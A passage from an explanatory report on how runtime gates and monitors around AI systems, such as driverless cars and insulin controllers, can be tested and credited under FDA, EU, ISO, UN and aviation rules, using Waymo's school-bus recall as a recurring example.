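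That distance is now within reach. Waymo had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025, and at the two million miles a week that NHTSA cited, its fleet would pass 275 million in early 2027. Less severe crashes are more common, so fewer miles are needed to estimate their rates. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because there were few such crashes, but even a 39% reduction would be substantial.

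Crash statistics can't show whether Waymo's cars obey a rule that rarely applies. Waymo said its school-bus defect caused no collisions, so dozens of illegal passes could have occurred without changing the injury figures. Measuring compliance requires counting encounters with stopped school buses. If a car met one every 5,000 miles, for example, showing that it breaks the rule less than once in 10,000 encounters would take 30,000 encounters without a violation, or 150 million miles. Driving that far would take almost a year and a half at two million miles a week.

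The software would also have to stay the same throughout. Waymo's fault came from a release in August 2025, so a perfect record before then would have been evidence about different software. The encounters would have to vary too. Passing the same bus on the same street a thousand times does not give a thousand independent trials, because a car that handles the first pass correctly will probably handle the others.

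### Misses add up over a long task

A low miss rate per output can still leave a high risk over a whole task. If a gate misses 1% of violations and an AI agent makes 50 forbidden proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%.

As Ray points out, this calculation assumes that the steps are alike and that the gate's errors on them are independent. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. It is 1% if the gate either catches all 50 proposals or misses all 50, as it might when the agent repeats the same wording. Fewer tasks then have a miss, but in those that do, every violation gets through. The chance is 50%, the sum of the 50 individual chances, if no task has more than one miss.

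A developer who can't justify assuming independence has to add up the miss rates for each violation. To keep the total risk to 1% over 50 violations, the miss rate on each must be no more than 0.02%. Under the calibration method for learned filters, certifying that rate takes at least 4,999 known violations, compared with 99 for a miss rate of 1%.

### Ways to learn more from less testing

Importance sampling simulates rare events more often than they occur, then corrects for this when estimating how often the system fails. Suppose a child runs out from behind a stopped bus in one encounter in 100,000 (an invented figure). Engineers simulate 10,000 encounters that all include the child, and the car hits the child in 20 of them, or 0.2%. Multiplying 0.2% by 1 in 100,000 gives an estimated rate of one collision in 50 million encounters. With ordinary simulation, engineers would have to run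 about a billion encounters to get the same 20 collisions.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated road users to create dangerous situations at the moments that matter most. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The estimate is accurate only if the simulation matches real driving conditions. If children run out ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. Simulated sensors may perform better than real ones in rain or glare, and a simulation leaves out any situation that nobody thought to include. Simulation could have exposed Waymo's school-bus fault only if someone had run the new release on scenes with stopped buses.

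Evidence gathered before testing can also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an assessor concludes from a small checker's proof and design that it is 90% likely to be perfect, and that an imperfect version would fail once in 1,000 cases. An imperfect checker would have a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If the checker passes them all, the chance that it is imperfect falls from 10% to about 0.5% by Bayes' rule.

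This reasoning depends heavily on the starting belief. If an imperfect version would fail only once in a million cases, the same 3,000 tests would leave the chance of imperfection at almost 10%. The initial 90% also needs justification, which is possible for a short, proven program but not for a large neural network. This reply therefore supports the small checker far more than the learned filter.

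Developers can also keep collecting evidence after release. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update a safety case while the system runs. In its example, a detector for traffic cones at roadworks found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in tests before release. The method turns these counts into three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the detector works (0.956), disbelief (0.043) and uncertainty (0.001).

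A monitor then checks whether the detector misses too large a share of the nearby cones in each camera frame. Frames without violations gradually raise the belief, while violations immediately shift some of it to disbelief. The researchers chose this rule over ordinary Bayesian updating because they wanted the belief to react quickly. A few new failures would hardly change a simple running average based on thousands of earlier successes.

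They demonstrated the method only in the CARLA simulator, which provides the position of every cone. A car on a real road doesn't have this information. If the monitor relies on the same detector that missed a cone, it will record no violation, so it needs another source of information that doesn't fail in the same way. For Waymo's cars in Austin, the enforcement cameras on school buses were such a source.

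## What regulators and standards accept as evidence in medicine and transport

Regulators rarely tell developers which kind of gate to build, but their rules favor some designs. Aviation and car standards let engineers base much of a safety argument on a small, independent checker. US medical law favors human review, and exempts some software altogether if a clinician can check the basis of its advice. Measured error rates are also important evidence in medicine, where the FDA clears AI that reads medical images largely on tests of its accuracy. Proofs about a trained network are the least established kind of evidence.

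### When software is a medical device in US law

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA infers that intent mainly from the maker's claims. A general chatbot sold without medical claims may therefore answer questions about medication without being a device, but the same model would probably be one if it were sold as a medication adviser.

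In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on how it reads the exemption. To qualify, software has to meet all four conditions in the statute, which appear in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the version dated 29 January:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
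- It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not directives.
- It lets that professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The guidance isn't binding, but its examples show where the agency draws the line.

| Software | Device? | Main reason |
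|---|---|---|
| Warns a doctor that a drug conflicts with a recorded allergy | No, if the doctor can review the basis | It gives a professional medical information to consider |
| Alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis | Yes | The decision is urgent, and the alarm is a specific diagnostic output |
| Checks a continuous glucose sensor every 30 minutes and notifies a doctor of low readings | Yes | Repeated readings are a pattern, and the decision is urgent |
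| Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient | Yes | The user isn't a professional, and the decision is urgent |

This gives designers an incentive to warn doctors rather than block their orders, even though blocking gives stronger protection. An allergy warning that a doctor can dismiss may not need FDA review, but a gate that blocks the order could count as directing the doctor's judgement, which would make it a device. The FDA's examples of drug-safety software are warnings, so they don't show whether such a gate would be a device.

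### How much weight the FDA puts on a clinician's review

Whether software meets the condition about reviewing the basis of a recommendation depends on what the clinician can see. The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the method and the data behind it in plain language, and report the results of validation studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for the patient.

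High accuracy doesn't replace this information. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The agency still counts it as a device, because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it used, whether the developer kept the test data separate, or what drove the recommendation. A simpler program that suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease can qualify for the exemption, because it discloses its inputs and their limitations.

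Software for urgent decisions never qualifies, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency also says time pressure increases automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The harmful answers that passed Wu and colleagues' gates could have led to either error.

The FDA's guidance is less clear about what counts as urgent. The 2022 version treated time pressure under the condition about recommendations, and the 2026 version moved it to the condition about independent review. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's overall approach stayed the same and that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision is time-critical. The FDA's examples help a little. The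 agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary clinical data, but it does regulate software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

The FDA's approach favours having a person review what the filter lets through, but its criterion is whether a clinician could review the advice, even if nobody does. The agency says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases. A hurried clinician could accept recommendations as quickly as doctors dismiss untailored drug alerts. A language model's advice is even harder to review because the model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

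### How an insulin limit gets through FDA review

Automated insulin dosing is never exempt, because it analyses sensor patterns and acts without a clinician. The FDA puts these controllers in class II, its middle risk class. The 2022 order that defined the device also set "special controls", which are conditions that every product of that type must meet.

The order sets no maximum dose. The manufacturer has to identify the hazards, choose measures to control them and show that those measures work in the finished product. For the invented cap of 6 units in 4 hours, the manufacturer might argue as follows.

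1. The hazard is that the AI orders enough insulin to make the wearer's glucose dangerously low.
2. The control is a gate that trims any dose that would take the total above 6 units.
3. The manufacturer documents how the gate affects treatment. For example, a low cap could leave glucose high for hours after a large meal.
4. A traceability record links the hazard to the gate, and the gate to the tests that validated it.
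5. The tests cover lost connections. If the pump delivers 3 units but its confirmation never arrives, a controller that counts the dose as undelivered could exceed the cap.

The FDA counts the gate as a risk control, but the application must also include clinical data from the kinds of people who will use the controller and a study showing that they can operate it safely. The controller may normally take readings only from glucose sensors, and send commands only to pumps, that are cleared for this use. These restrictions reduce the risk of false information.

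The order doesn't require a mathematical proof. A manufacturer could offer one for a gate this simple or rely on testing. Either way, it would need the clinical data, because a dose within the cap can still leave glucose at an unsafe level.

### Plans for changing an AI device

A manufacturer generally needs new FDA clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model could easily do that, so developers of AI devices would have to submit new applications for many updates. In 2022, Congress gave manufacturers an alternative by allowing predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes its future changes in the original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make those changes without applying again.

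Under the agency's guidance, finalised in December 2024, a plan for changing an AI device should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, an insulin company might plan to retrain its glucose predictor every three months on new data. It could promise to release the new version only if it is at least as accurate as the old one on a fixed test set, including at low glucose levels. Otherwise, the old version would stay in use.

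A separate gate should make such a plan easier to defend, because the cap stays the same whatever the new model proposes. If the manufacturer wanted to raise the cap from 6 to 8 units and the plan did not cover that change, it would have to assess whether the change needed a new clearance. For a limit on insulin, it very likely would.

Generative AI fits this system badly. A plan has to specify changes in advance, but a company that builds a medical product on a commercial chatbot may not control when the vendor updates the underlying model. The chatbot can also give far more kinds of answers than a clinical study could cover. The FDA consulted its digital health advisers about generative AI devices in November 2024 and about mental health chatbots a year later, but its January 2026 guidance sets no separate conditions for generative AI. Covington lists the lack of guidance on AI and on consumer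 tools among the document's main gaps.

The FDA treats software that gives treatment recommendations to patients as a device, even if a doctor could use the same software without FDA review. It may choose not to enforce the rules, as it has signalled for Utah's prescription renewals, so a developer can't infer from the agency's inaction that a product isn't covered by the law.

### European rules for medical AI

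Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers of software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually need approval from a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to assess products. The risk class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. Closed-loop systems, which measure a patient and adjust treatment by themselves, go into class III, the highest. An automated insulin system can therefore have a stricter classification in Europe than in the United States.

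The regulation also ranks ways of controlling risk. Manufacturers must first reduce risks through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms for the risks that remain, and finally give users warnings and training. A dosing program that can't express a dose above the limit arguably counts as safe design, while a gate around an unrestricted program is a protective measure. This ranking is the clearest official support for making forbidden outputs impossible.

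The risk management process assumes that a manufacturer can state the intended use, list the risks and then control them. Onitiu (2025), in *LLMs in medicine require new forms of risk management*, summarises Oxford research that found this sequence suits language models poorly because new uses and risks emerge as people adapt them. She and her colleagues would keep the regulation but have developers examine different uses and trade-offs before settling on an intended use. This would help a hospital identify missing output rules, but it wouldn't establish how low a miss rate has to be.

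The EU's AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Developers must declare accuracy figures, design the system so that people can oversee and stop it, and warn those people about automation bias. The Act draws on both the filter position and the human one, but still requires risk control alongside them.

These duties aren't in force yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency patient triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed taking medical devices out of the direct scope of most of these duties.

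Like US law, the AI Act allows for planned changes. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. But when a system keeps learning, changes to it don't count as substantial modifications if the developer specified them in advance and the initial assessment covered them.

### How a car's checker carries the safety requirement

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of car electronics, contains a rule that closely matches the Simplex design. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could prevent the harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Functions that need only ordinary quality management get the label QM.

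Developing a large driving model to level D would be extremely difficult. The standard instead lets engineers split a requirement between two elements, which is called decomposition. A level D requirement can become D and QM, C and A, or B and B. When one element performs a function and the other monitors it, the monitor should get the higher level. A learned planner could then be rated QM and a small collision checker level D.

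The split is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent, and engineers must analyse two ways they might not be.

- A common cause can disable both. Examples include a failed power supply, a blinded camera and a mistaken requirement that both teams followed.
- One element's failure can spread to the other. The learned planner might overwrite the checker's memory or take up so much processing time that the checker responds late.

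If the developer can't demonstrate that the two elements are independent, both must meet the original level. Shared parts, such as the switch that hands control to the backup, must also meet that level. The standard therefore gives a gate substantial credit only if the developer provides evidence about whether the elements fail together.

This is why the link from learned lane detection to the checker in *Synergistic Simplex* is contentious. The checker's geometric obstacle detector is a better candidate for the high level, because engineers can state in advance which obstacles it will find. A checker for the school-bus rule is a poor candidate, because it would need a trained network to detect flashing lights.

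### Failures without a fault

*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO 26262 as covering hardware faults and software errors, and ISO 21448 as covering functions that are inadequate for the situation. If a camera network works as its engineers built it but fails to recognise a school bus in low sun, the failure falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262, because nothing has malfunctioned.

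Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for conditions, like low sun, that trigger such failures, and sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then improve the system or restrict where it operates until the known hazardous scenarios pose an acceptable risk. They also have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios and argue that few remain. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs could support that argument, though nobody has yet shown that these monitors are reliable enough for driving.

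ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI. It covers the choice of training and test data, safety requirements for the model, and monitoring after release. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue before experts agree on a full standard. Like ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 gives developers a process for gathering evidence but sets no maximum miss rate.

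UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, asks for a safety case covering the whole vehicle. Its main author was Koopman, who criticised Waymo's record around school buses. Developers may choose their own design and tests, but must support every claim with evidence and have an independent assessor review the argument. They must also choose safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds in use.

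Suppose the safety case claims that the car passes a stopped school bus less than once in 10,000 encounters. An indicator would count encounters and violations, and too many violations would show that the claim was wrong even if nobody had been hurt. General measures of risk, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision, can't do this because they wouldn't register an illegal pass with an empty road ahead. GlobalAutoRegs, a tracker of vehicle regulations, summarises a European Commission presentation in which researchers tested these two measures on a dataset with 1,402 crashes. Distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.832.

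Updates can invalidate all of this evidence. Andreasyan and colleagues point out that every remote update to a car can require engineers to test it again and regenerate their evidence. A small checker limits this work, but only for the rules it enforces.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems. The rules require a driverless system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life.

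The rules set few simple pass/fail thresholds. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a session report in which the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests. A manufacturer can therefore get credit for a gate, but has to persuade the authority that the gate deserves it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) also describes a duty to report critical and significant occurrences.

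The forum adopted two versions because countries belong to two treaties. The version for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals is not in force as of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July under the provisional number 185. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) had given an estimate of about a month for this.

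The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a treaty that includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text. A country that decides it can't do so has to explain why in writing. The UN vote therefore doesn't require American companies to get their cars approved.

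*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets procedures for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended them in March 2026. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for authorising vehicles and licensing operators, though Gardner notes that much of the detail still has to come from secondary legislation.

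Officials are already revising the UN text, and several of the papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarises concern problems with gates and fallbacks. Britain found requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment method. It also suggested possible new requirements for how a car performs when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive, as happened to some Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut. Japan wants to examine systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Such a model also has fewer places to put an independent checker.

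### Recalls in the United States

American car makers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, and they don't need approval before they sell it. State traffic laws, not those standards, govern how an automated driver must behave at a stopped school bus. Some states also require permits for driverless cars, but no federal official has to accept a safety case.

NHTSA acts mainly when evidence of a defect appears. It can investigate, demand information and order a recall if the defect poses an unreasonable risk. A company that finds a safety defect itself must notify the agency within five working days. Waymo's school-bus recall followed this route, and NHTSA opened a follow-up query in November 2026 to examine whether the remedy worked.

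NHTSA also collects crash reports from companies that operate automated vehicles. In 2026, it asked for approval to continue collecting them for another three years, with lighter requirements focused on safety-critical information. The reports help investigators find dangerous software, but companies don't have to report an illegal pass that causes no crash.

The agency is considering broader guidance, which would be voluntary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency opened a consultation on 31 July 2026, with comments due by 31 July 2027, and the guidance may cover safety cases, remote assistance and compliance with different states' laws. Until then, a US developer can cite its gate in a published safety case, but there is no federal approval process in which the gate could count as evidence.

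### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation has the most explicit standard for the Simplex approach. ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for drones and broadened in 2021, uses the same monitor, switch and simple backup around a complex function that engineers can't assure by conventional means. It adds a component that checks the inputs so that the monitor doesn't act on bad data.

Engineers have to develop these protective parts to the level of assurance that the hazard requires. The complex function can have a lower level, because the aircraft's safety no longer depends on it alone. A gate gets less direct credit in medicine, where the whole device still needs clinical evidence. ASTM is a private standards body, so an applicant still has to persuade the aviation authority that the method suits a particular aircraft.

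Rules for trusting the learned component itself are less developed. Under conventional aviation software standards, engineers are expected to trace code back to written requirements, but they cannot do this for a neural network's individual weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its second set of guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers AI that assists or works alongside people, and calls for evidence about the training data, the learning process and the conditions in which the model will operate. In November 2025, the agency proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

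The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. The draft mainly covers models that engineers train beforehand and then freeze, which avoids having to approve software that keeps changing in flight.

### Who writes the rule, and who reports when it fails

The same gate could face quite different demands depending on where a company used it.

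| Sector | Who writes the output rule | Credit for a gate | New approval after a change | Who reports failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The manufacturer, within FDA conditions | Yes, as a risk control alongside clinical evidence | For significant changes, unless an authorised plan covers them | Manufacturers, and hospitals for deaths and serious injuries |
| EU medical devices | The manufacturer, within general safety requirements | Yes, but safe design comes first | For significant changes | Manufacturers |
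| US driverless cars | States write traffic law, and the developer turns it into software | No federal approval in which to claim it | No federal approval | Developers, for crashes and safety defects |
| Driverless cars under the UN regulation, once in force | Countries write traffic law, and the manufacturer turns it into software | Yes, if the safety case justifies it | Potentially, if the change affects the approval | Manufacturers, for critical and significant occurrences |
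| Civil aircraft | The applicant, within the authority's requirements | Yes, explicitly under ASTM F3269 if the authority accepts it | For changes to the approved design | Manufacturers and operators |

If developers write the rule, a company could, for example, set an insulin cap too high and then prove perfect compliance with it. The FDA addresses this by reviewing the hazards and clinical results as well as the gate. Legislators have already set the rule for school buses, but the company decides how to translate it, and no federal reviewer checks the translation before release.

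Changing the model also carries different risks from changing the gate, but few approval rules distinguish between them. A small edit to a separate gate could remove a guarantee that retraining the driving model would leave intact. It would make sense to approve changes to the gate more strictly than changes to the model, but only for rules that the gate fully enforces. Waymo's school-bus fault, which followed a change to the driving software's predictions, shows the danger of extending this to other rules.

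Reporting duties mostly begin with harm. In the United States, device manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred. The deadline is five working days if urgent action is necessary. In the EU, the usual limit for a serious incident is 15 days, or 10 after a death. The US malfunction rule is valuable for gates because the FDA can learn of a miss before anyone is hurt.

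### Approval before release or correction after it

Supporters of approval before release argue that fixing a defect after release is too late for the people who encounter it first. Waymo's cars drove with the school-bus fault for about three months before the company finished installing a fix. Unlike one bad driver, a software fault can also affect a whole fleet at once. An outside reviewer might have asked for tests with stopped buses before the release.

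Correction after release also depends on somebody noticing the failure, and not every school bus has a camera to record it. Medical failures can be even harder to notice, because a patient who becomes ill after a prescription is wrongly renewed may have become ill anyway.

Those who favour correction reply that no review can find every rare failure beforehand, and the testing arithmetic supports this. An official reading a long safety case could easily have missed the conflict between rules that caused Waymo's fault. Approval can also slow repairs, and requiring it for every update might have delayed the fix for the school-bus fault.

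Delaying a new system harms people if it is safer than what it replaces, as the crash comparison by Kusano and colleagues suggests Waymo's cars are. Even if the benefit were much smaller than they found, a year's delay would still do serious harm. In medicine, the FDA has moved some way towards this view. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the January guidance as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without prior review.

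Both sides are partly right, and some regulators already combine their methods. Predetermined change plans let the FDA review a device's update method once instead of reviewing each update. The UN rules require a safety case before approval and monitoring afterwards. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation (FIA), calls them the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested going further towards continuous oversight. Under its proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would assess how a company manages its AI instead of approving each new version of a model.

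The case for prior approval is strongest for rules like the insulin cap. The gate is small, enforces a numeric limit, and rarely needs to change, so outside reviewers can find most of what might go wrong with little effort. A driving model changes often and has to handle situations that no reviewer can list. A sensible minimum for driving models would be to test each release on every traffic law that applies to it, including rarely triggered ones, and to rely on monitoring for problems the tests don't cover.

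Monitoring of that kind needs records of violations and near misses. Ferrando argues that certification should accept evidence gathered while a system runs, in addition to evidence from before deployment. A gate could supply much of this evidence by logging each block, each handoff and what happened next, but the log would omit violations the gate failed to detect. Insulin controllers must already store their commands, alarms and malfunctions for later audit. No standing federal rule requires a driverless-car company to report each time one of its cars illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.
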